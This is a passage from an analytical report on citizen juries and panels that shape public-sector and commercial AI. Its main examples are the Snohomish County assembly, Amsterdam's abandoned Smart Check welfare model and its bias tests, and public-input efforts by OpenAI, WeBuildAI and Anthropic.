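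The jury at least drew attention within the health system. The college that trains radiologists in Australia and New Zealand promised to respond publicly to the recommendations. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists two further results, a 12-member consumer panel on AI and an invitation for the lead researcher to join a New South Wales taskforce and help put the recommendations into practice.

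### Tools already in use in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, Washington, has more than 870,000 residents. Its council voted three to one to approve a plan for a civic assembly on the county's own use of AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*. Local reporters had helped prompt the plan by revealing that city officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy.

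Civic Genius, a nonprofit, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. They recruited 40 residents and offered each $500 for about 40 hours. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that 40 people deliberated, but that was the number recruited.

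In National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the organisers describe the assembly's job as considering how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". This assumes that the county will use AI, and it mentions efficiency but not fairness. One member, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to stop the county from using AI altogether but came to see this as "completely not an option".

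Another member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept cutting short discussion of the environmental effects of data centres. The director of Civic Genius, Jillian Youngblood, replied that they had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others then wrote their own environmental recommendations, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix. The organisers in Brussels also kept a subject off the agenda, but they gave jurors no similar way to record their views. An appendix takes little work to add and lets the council see what the panel's charge left out.

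KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that members were surprised to learn how much AI the county already had, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read number plates, and Cora, a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member wondered why they were there if the county was already using all this. Another thought Cora might have an implicit bias.

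Nobody at the assembly could tell them whether it did. The speakers included professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. This was a mistake, because a manager who answers questions for an hour and then leaves poses little threat to independence, and the people who run a tool are the most likely to know how often it fails. Councilmember Nate Nehring had suggested sending IT staff.

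In an exercise called "civic theatre", members acted out imagined situations. In one, a person having a heart attack called an AI phone operator that failed to recognise the emergency. In another, a resident confronted an official about data centres. Both scenes showed AI causing trouble, and the first involved a system the county doesn't have, since people still answer its emergency calls. A fairer programme would also have included a scene in which Cora prompted a tired operator to ask the right question.

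The members' own questions were often very good. Al Hleileh, head of the company Civic Marketplace, told the assembly about AI and was struck that members asked whether a system could be wrong about a particular person, not just on average. (His company supported Barrett and Greene's article, which quotes him.) Members also asked who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a benefit or a permit, and whether the person concerned would find out.

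On the last weekend, the panel members voted anonymously by phone, and each recommendation needed 80% support. The votes appeared on a big screen as they came in, which was a weakness because late voters could see which way the vote was going. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 recommendations passed. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. A proposal to use AI to help employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote.

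The recommendation most relevant to fairness, which got more than 95% support, was that a county employee should check any algorithmic result that harms a resident and offer the resident a way to appeal. In the welfare example, an employee would have to check all 380 flagged applications if being investigated counts as harm. That could spare many of the 170 blameless applicants an investigation, provided that the employee doesn't simply agree with the software.

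A second recommendation, also with more than 95% support, is for regular audits of each system's accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency. It doesn't mention differences between groups. Unless auditors report results for each group separately, a system could pass while wrongly flagging one group twice as often as another.

Members presented their report to the council in July 2026, and the council recognized their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). This recognition did not mean the council had adopted the recommendations. Councilmember Jared Mead had already said that it probably couldn't adopt all of them, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away.

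### What 110 people noticed on their own

People already have some ideas about fairness when they join a panel. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) looked for these ideas in 110 people recruited online. They described 13 government uses of AI, based on real cases such as allocating housing money and detecting immigration fraud. Each participant worked alone on up to three of them. For each system, participants rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5, named groups that it might harm, and said which group mattered most when designers tried to limit bias.

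Participants gave systems for detecting immigration fraud an average risk rating of 4.3, compared with 3.1 for systems that manage renewable energy. Their ratings tended to rise with the researchers' own scores for how serious the harm from each system could be, but moving from the bottom to the top of the researchers' five-point scale added only about half a point. The biggest disagreement was over software that evaluates teaching materials. The researchers considered it the least serious case, while participants gave it 4.0, one of their highest ratings. Participants may have been right, since bad teaching materials can affect every child in a school.

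About 82% of participants' answers included at least one of the groups the researchers expected, but on average the answers included only half of those groups. Participants were good at spotting risks to racial minorities but often missed risks connected with age or gender. They thought of parents in only 29% of the cases where the researchers expected them to.

Jackson and colleagues also report a gap between noticing bias and prioritising it. Participants named veterans and parents more often as groups at risk than as groups for designers to focus on. The reverse was true of poorer people. The researchers suggest that people may recognise a group as vulnerable but struggle to turn that recognition into a design choice.

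The evidence for the gap is weak. The researchers measured it with standardised residuals, which show how far each count is from what it would be if both questions had produced the same mix of answers. Statisticians usually look for a value above 2 or below -2 before treating a difference as meaningful, and the largest the researchers report is 1.52. The wording of the questions could also have produced a gap. Participants could name several groups as at risk, but the second question asked which one was most important, so some groups were bound to drop out. For example, someone who noticed a risk to veterans may have left them out of the second answer because they could pick only one group and chose poor people.

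To prepare, participants watched a three-minute video about bias in AI, and the researchers excluded anyone who then failed a short test. Participants also saw sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker who cares about housing and jobs. Jackson and colleagues accept that this example may have steered people towards social equality.

For someone running a jury, the most useful finding is the list of groups that people forget. If six jurors each independently have a 29% chance of thinking of parents, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. The study doesn't show whether that juror would speak up or whether the others would listen, because its participants never spoke to each other. A facilitator could hand out a checklist of groups after the jurors have made their own list.

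Working alone also let people contradict themselves. In a separate set of questions, 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but about half agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those needs or well-being. At least 39% therefore agreed with both statements. Some may have misread a question, and others may have had different kinds of system in mind. In a jury, someone would probably have asked them what they meant.

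The study therefore supports only the claim that lay people can give sensible first reactions to a system from a short description. Its results can't be used to predict a jury's verdict, because its participants had no witnesses to question, probably had no personal stake in the systems, and never had to agree on a rule that would leave some people worse off.

### Where panels agree and differ

The panels mostly accepted AI on conditions. The charges to the RSA's jury and the Australian jury allowed them to reject it, but both recommended safeguards instead. The most common safeguard was independent oversight. The Australian jury wanted a board whose chair had no ties to the health system or investors. The Snohomish assembly wanted a board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would be less independent but include people who know the tools.

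Agreement among panels in different countries may not show what the public wants. Some of it probably comes from the organisers, who tend to brief panels on similar problems and then ask them to set conditions. Oversight is also an easy condition to accept, because people can vote for a watchdog without agreeing on what it should count as unfair.

The juries disagreed more about explanations. In the two medical cases, the Manchester and Coventry juries overwhelmingly chose greater accuracy over explanations. The Australians wanted medical AI to match or beat current care, and wanted developers to disclose its training data and flaws. They also favoured free and open-source software, which outsiders can inspect. This difference may reflect the questions they were asked rather than their values, because the English jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation, while the Australians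 could ask for both.

Panels also differed on how much error to allow. One group at the Snohomish assembly proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%. The Australians compared AI with current practice instead. If wrong flags and missed cases count equally, the welfare tool makes 260 mistakes in 2,000 applications, an error rate of 13%, so it would pass the 15% limit but fail one near 5%. But a useless tool that never flagged anyone would also pass the 15% limit, because it would miss all 300 cases that merit investigation, an error rate of exactly 15%.

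The Australian approach avoids this problem by comparing the tool with what the office would do without it. The tool would be a clear improvement if the office now used the lottery described earlier, which would get 28% of applications wrong. It would be worse than using experienced caseworkers if they got only 10% wrong. Neither approach limits how unequally the mistakes fall on different groups, so a jury would have to add such a limit itself.

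Real error data played little part in any of these discussions. The accuracy figures in Manchester and Coventry were imaginary, the Brussels jurors had none, and the Snohomish County staff who might have had real ones did not attend. This is probably partly because charities and universities organise so many of the panels. They can ask a panel almost any question, but the records needed to test a working tool belong to the office that uses it or the company that sells it, and both may be reluctant to show its mistakes to outsiders. Amsterdam's welfare office came closer than most when it consulted its Participation Council about a screening tool it was developing.

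## A worked case from Amsterdam's welfare office

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed closer investigation. A panel of benefit recipients and their advocates studied the tool and told the city to stop. The city removed some of the data the panel objected to, tried the tool on real applicants anyway, and then abandoned it. The public record is unusually full because the city gave its model and test results to reporters from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom. Their joint article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is available from the Pulitzer Center.

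The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy.

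Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first selection, sending fewer people to investigators but finding errors in a larger share of their cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid has to pay back the excess. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

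The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about each applicant and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, shows that the information covered the applicant's address and housing, income, assets and any earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. They chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts raised a score. A flag didn't stop a payment by itself. One employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, made the decision.

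The training data were a weak point. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if staff had been harsher on one group, it could learn to do the same. The city admitted that judgments about which cases merited investigation were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled as meriting investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*), and this mismatch later caused problems.

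### What the Participation Council was shown and what it answered

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), a municipal ordinance, set up the Participation Council and its rules. The council was a standing body that advised the city on welfare. It had up to 15 members, with at least a third of the seats for benefit recipients speaking for themselves. The rest were for organisations that represented them, such as trade unions, with no more than one seat each. The city's executive appointed the members, normally on the council's own nomination. The council could give advice whether or not anyone asked. The executive had to weigh that advice expressly, but didn't have to follow it or reply in writing.

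In late 2021 the Smart Check team gave the members a detailed presentation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the presentation covered the tool's purpose, its data, the factors it considered, an analysis of bias, and how it would change the staff's work. The members asked questions and discussed the answers with the team. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, told the reporters that the members wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Two more meetings followed.

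In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, for three main reasons. It thought the tool discriminated by treating facts such as an applicant's year of birth as signs of risk. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city running algorithms on residents' data without openness or democratic control.

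The second objection is stronger than it may look. Suppose a tool, like the one in this report's running example, catches 70% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, it will flag 21 of those and 97 from blameless people. The city could fairly reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes that would leave people in debt, which are more common than fraud. But neither that reply nor any accuracy test could settle whether finding those mistakes justifies scoring every applicant.

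The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, which represented the people the tool would score, refused to approve it.

The council's advice changed the design. Both the city's platform and the reporters credit it with the removal of potentially discriminatory variables, and the reporters mention age in particular and a shorter list of variables overall. According to the platform, the team also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but the platform doesn't describe any specific safeguard. The council then stopped taking part in the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, thought its members would never have approved, saying "There was too much emotion in that group."

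### The bias tests and the correction

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts tried the model on recent applications, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results could have ended the project. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

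The size of the bias depended on how the city measured it. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of blameless people (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Blameless, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

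The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. But it divides by the whole group, including people whose applications did merit investigation and who therefore can't be wrongly flagged. If a group has many such people, its figure will look low even when its blameless members run a high risk. The false positive rate counts only blameless applicants, and on that measure non-Dutch applicants were about 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. On the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants were worse off, because flags on them were more often wrong. As the running example showed, a model usually can't satisfy all such measures at once.

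Citizen panels are meant for decisions like choosing between these rows. Neither the city's account nor the reporters' mentions the Participation Council having a say in that choice.

The analysts tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and they did the opposite among cases that hadn't. This weakened the link between nationality and risk in the data, and the gap almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

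But the analysts had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the false positive gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined. A panel that included parents might have asked how the system treated them, but the Participation Council had withdrawn by then.

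Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, pointed out a more general problem in a letter to officials. A model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Nobody can test every combination of characteristics, and bias against smaller groups is harder to detect.

### The live pilot

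In spring 2023 the city published its plans in the Algorithm Register, stating that the model treated groups more equally than the existing method on almost all sensitive characteristics. The elected city council heard about the project only in March, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to decide.

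The pilot ran from April to August according to the city's platform, though Lighthouse Reports dates it from June. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias came back, but against different people:

| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
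| First model | Non-Dutch more often | Men more often |
| Reweighted model in testing | Almost equal | Men more often |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch more often | Women 22% more often |

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The pilot's pattern matches the caseworkers' own, which may be a coincidence. But city staff decided whether each flag was justified, so their habits could have influenced both sets of figures.

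The two accounts of the pilot disagree. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations went up and that the model was hardly any better at finding applications that merited investigation. On performance, Lighthouse is more convincing because it published its data and code, while openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse thinks the model flagged more applications because its threshold was too low, which would fit the training data, where over half the cases merited investigation. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but it had no such simple way to fix the bias.

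The reporters and the city may be describing the same results on bias. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men (15%) and 146 of the women, about 22% more. Even if the model treated men and women equally, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The reporters could therefore correctly say that women had fared worse, and the city could correctly say that it wasn't sure the model was to blame. De Koning said the team could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

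### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that the tool would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination.

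The evaluation then went to a committee of the city council. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for an extra technical session, which took place in March 2024. On 17 April, councillors agreed with the alderman's decision. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to autumn 2024.) The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The pilot's results were probably the main reason the city stopped the project. In March 2022 the Participation Council had told the city to stop, and de Zwart had objected before the pilot began, but the city carried on both times. It stopped about three months after the pilot ended. De Koning explained why the project had survived its earlier tests: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued despite the council's objection.

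The decision also depended on a political judgment about how much doubt the city could accept after the childcare scandal. De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, and an alderman more willing to take risks could have agreed. Groot Wassink told councillors that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports writes that political pressure was growing.

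The effect of the Participatieraad's objection is the hardest of the three to judge. It may have made politicians more alert to discrimination, or made a disappointing pilot harder to defend. The published accounts don't show that Groot Wassink or the councillors acted on it. According to the city's platform, the councillors' concerns "reflected those of the Participatieraad", but the pilot, de Zwart or the newspapers could have led the councillors to the same concerns.

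### A "crucial role" or a refusal

The city's platform concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role in the development phase" of Smart Check. But Van der Vliet told the reporters, "We distrusted it from the start. Everyone was against it."

Both accounts can be true, because the platform is describing what happened to the design and van der Vliet is describing what the members wanted. The members asked the city to drop the tool, but it improved the tool instead, taking only the advice that was compatible with going ahead. Removing year of birth was still worthwhile, but "crucial" is too strong. The published biases concerned nationality, gender and parenthood, and removing age could not be expected to fix them. Even without direct information on gender or nationality, the model was biased on both.

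The members also predicted the outcome better than the experts who approved the project. Van der Vliet said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" they had opposed the pilot. One correct prediction doesn't prove they understood the model better, since people who distrust every such system will be right whenever one fails. Their argument about proportionality is stronger evidence of good judgment, because it didn't depend on how the pilot turned out.

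After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It has promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old method discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates would rather the city had dealt with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and its distrust of claimants.

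### How a standing council differs from a jury

The Participation Council's members were not chosen by lottery and spoke for claimants rather than for the whole city, although an openresearch.amsterdam article calls the council a "citizen panel" and mentions it alongside the European Commission's panels. Their advice is good evidence that organised claimants opposed Smart Check, but it doesn't show what a cross-section of Amsterdam would have concluded after hearing several days of evidence. Taxpayers who never claim benefits might have accepted the tool. But such a cross-section could easily have misjudged what claimants wanted, as non-claimants did in the Max Planck study.

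As a standing body, the council had two advantages. Its members already knew how the welfare office treated people. They also had no instructions limiting them to discussing improvements to the tool, so they could reject it outright, which the jurors in Brussels had no proper chance to do. The members turned down the city's project even though the city appointed and funded them and supplied their secretary.

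There were disadvantages too. The team that built the tool also presented it, as in Microsoft's community jury, and neither account mentions an outside critic addressing the members. If the members distrusted the tool from the start, we can learn little from their verdict about how they weighed the evidence. After they withdrew, the analysts decided how to correct the model without any formal body of claimants, although this stage involved the hardest choices about fairness. An office in this position could publish the panel's refusal and ask the members to keep reviewing test results without endorsing the project.

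The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before the city council voted on Smart Check in April. It did so because an evaluation found that the system wasn't working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The published decision doesn't mention Smart Check. A successor with six to twelve members followed under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). Its advice isn't binding either, and city staff write it up according to the members' wishes. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, officially to give other people a turn, so if Amsterdam proposes another such tool, the new council won't include anyone who reviewed Smart Check as a member of the Participation Council.

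## Evidence that panels change designs

A panel has changed a design if the system, or the rules for using it, would have been different without the panel. Organisers can rarely show this, and the evidence they offer instead varies in quality. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it might look like for the welfare tool | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
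| Participants say they were heard | 20 of 24 jurors agree that the office listened | People can enjoy a process that changes nothing |
| The commissioner says it listened | The office credits the jury in its annual report | The office benefits from saying so |
| A document changed | A new policy requires a caseworker to check every flag | Staff may ignore the policy |
| The system changed | The vendor removes a variable or raises the threshold | The change may not help anyone |
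| Outcomes changed | Fewer blameless applicants lose their payments | Something else may have caused the fall |

Participants' satisfaction is easy to measure but is weak evidence that they influenced a design. In the experiment with AI facilitators and charities, people trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI had shifted their decisions. Amsterdam's Participation Council got the city to change its system, but removing age from the model didn't prevent the biases that appeared later. Evidence of better outcomes is the rarest kind, though the American consultation on donated kidneys may be an example. Microsoft's community jury has no published use cases, so it provides no evidence to rank.

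### What would have happened anyway

Even a measured improvement in outcomes needs a comparison. Suppose the welfare tool wrongly flags 90 of the 900 blameless applicants in the second group. The office holds a jury, the vendor releases a new version, and the number falls to 60. The office could announce that its jury had spared 30 people an investigation, even though the new version might have done the same without a jury.

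Suppose a neighbouring city uses the same tool but held no jury. Its figure fell from 90 to 65 over the same period because the vendor's routine update fixed a fault in the data. We can then credit the jury with a drop of about five people rather than 30, and a difference of five could easily be chance.

The neighbouring city may also be a poor comparison. Offices that choose to hold a jury are probably more worried about fairness than offices that don't, and might have made more changes anyway. The best solution is to decide by lottery which offices hold a jury, but almost nobody has done this. An easier, partial solution is for the commissioner to publish its draft design and any changes it already plans before the jury meets, so that outsiders can see which changes came later.

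### The British guidance on explaining AI decisions

The Manchester and Coventry juries have a well-documented link to official guidance. In 2018 the British government asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance for organisations on explaining AI decisions. According to the ICO's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, the two bodies drew on citizens' juries and on discussions with industry. WiredGov's *ICO launch explainable AI interim report* summarises the strongest message from this research as "context is key", meaning that people's need for an explanation depends heavily on the kind of decision.

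The draft guidance that followed in December 2019 had four principles, including one to consider context. Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Draft Guidance On Explaining Decisions Made With AI* lists the factors organisations should take into account, including the field they work in, the urgency of the decision and the audience for the explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues write that their findings from the juries "informed" the final version, which came out in May 2020.

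This is good evidence that the document agreed with what jurors thought, but weaker evidence that the jurors influenced it. The industry discussions fed into the same research, and a regulator writing for hospitals, banks and police forces would probably have told them to consider context anyway. The ICO also part-funded the juries, and its staff helped to write the study that reports the juries' influence. A draft from before February 2019 would help to show what the juries added.

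The guidance also followed the votes only in part. Most jurors were willing to give up explanations in the two medical cases, but the draft still told organisations to explain their decisions to people "in a meaningful way". Van der Veer and colleagues had concluded more cautiously from the votes that policymakers should set different rules for different fields.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the guidance led any organisation to explain a decision differently. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. An act of June 2025 has since relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions, and the ICO put the guidance under review. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the ICO has also consulted on new guidance about such decisions. The juries' influence on official advice may therefore not last.

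### Panels that review policy papers

Diverse Voices, a method from the University of Washington, aims only to improve documents. Organisers show a draft policy paper to small panels of "experiential experts", people who belong to or work with a group that the authors may have overlooked. Young, Magassa and Friedman described two trials in *Toward inclusive tech policy design* (2019). In one, panels of disabled people, women, and current or former prisoners read a paper on augmented reality, which overlays computer images on what a person sees. In the other, young people, people who don't drive, and people on extremely low incomes read a strategy for driverless vehicles.

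The panels in both trials found serious gaps in the drafts. However, they were not juries or cross-sections of the public, and they did not have to reach a verdict. They also worked with sympathetic authors, since both papers came from the same university as the method. Changing a paragraph in a university paper is easy, but changing a tool that an office has already bought may mean renegotiating a contract. The method would suit the welfare office's letters and draft contract better than its choice between measures of fairness.

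### OpenAI's rules for its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its AI models should behave. When OpenAI revised the document in February 2025, it was already running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a larger effort to revise the text based on public opinion.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking. This was a survey rather than a jury, because participants gave their own preferences and didn't have to reach a shared view.

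OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, ranking them at random would already give 50%. Earlier training on human preferences had probably also influenced the model's rankings, as OpenAI acknowledges, so some of the agreement may have little to do with the Spec.

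Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes with help from AI. Staff reviewed the proposals, and the company adopted some. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, reproduces one. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allows political content written for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Both versions forbid content that manipulates people by exploiting their particular characteristics.

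The new political wording is a small change that, under OpenAI's distinction, clarifies the existing rules rather than changing a principle. The company did not adopt two other popular proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because it could make large-scale political targeting easier. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but said it needed better safeguards first.

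OpenAI's decision to overrule participants on political targeting is easy to defend. Participants saw one prompt at a time and had no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million personalised messages. A jury could have heard a witness on this danger and might have reached the same conclusion as OpenAI. The case also shows that OpenAI makes the final decision. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback is one of several sources of changes, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

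The exercise shows that OpenAI changed the Model Spec, but it is weak evidence that the company's models behave differently. The models don't yet follow the Model Spec completely, partly because training can lag behind the text. OpenAI also never asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It did publish the data, so other researchers can check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

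### Models that vote on food donations

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues went further in *WeBuildAI* (2019) by letting people shape how an algorithm worked. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that feed people. Somebody has to choose which organisation gets each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer a long drive, but a more distant one may serve a poorer neighbourhood.

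The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty, and said which should get the food. The researchers used these answers to build a model of each participant's priorities. Participants could also write their own rules, and then choose whether the model or the rules represented them better.

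When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each recipient points for its place in each ranking. With three recipients, for example, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. The recipients with the most points go to the top of the list.

In a test on past donations, the combined algorithm distributed food more fairly than the charity's staff had. This is stronger evidence than a changed policy paper because it compares the algorithm's choices with what the staff actually did with the same kind of donation. But the test used old records, so it doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new routes or whether more people would have eaten.

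The comparison also doesn't show whether any improvement came from participation or from automation. The charity's staff had to decide quickly while doing other work, and any consistent rule that took account of poverty might have improved on their choices. A fairer test would have included an algorithm designed by the researchers alone.

WeBuildAI was not a jury either, since people built their models individually and the software combined them. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call this kind of stand-in a proxy. One researcher told them that a proxy was a practical solution because people can't vote "like 100 times a day". That is true, but a model built from someone's answers doesn't adjust when circumstances change. If a bus route closes and a neighbourhood loses its only supermarket, the people concerned would have to update their models.

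The method could work for a welfare office that has to rank applications, since jurors could compare pairs of cases. It is less useful for deciding whether to rank applications at all.

### A model trained on public principles

The most carefully controlled comparison comes from Anthropic, an AI company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained two language models that differed only in whether the principles they learned from came from the public or from Anthropic.

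Developers trained both models with Constitutional AI. In this technique, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. They then train the model to prefer the better answers. Anthropic's own constitution drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

For the public version, the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.

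Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group who agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group who agreed:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂

The researchers took the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. In practice, this meant that a statement needed a score of at least 0.723. Three imaginary statements show how the rule works:

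| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Score | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with both groups | 90% | 85% | 0.77 | Yes |
| Divides the groups | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | No |
| Opposed by a 5% minority spread across both groups | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |

The two groups had 708 and 386 members, so the statement that divides them would fail even if about 79% of all participants agreed with it. (The groups add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 people in the sample, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority that votes differently on many subjects, because Polis will probably put its members in a separate group, but it doesn't protect a small minority that disagrees with everyone else about one thing. If welfare claimants made up 5% of each group and all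 of them opposed a statement, it could still pass easily.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour.

The researchers then tested both models for social bias using BBQ, a set of questions that the model can't answer from the information it has. The model might be told about an older and a younger employee, for example, and asked which of them forgot a password. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that names the older employee is relying on a stereotype. The model with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, such as age and disability, and the difference was relatively large for disability.

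The gain came with little loss elsewhere. The public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.4% for the other model, and 85.6% compared with 85.2% on school mathematics. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution seems to have done slightly better, by 22 Elo points, which means that people would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant.

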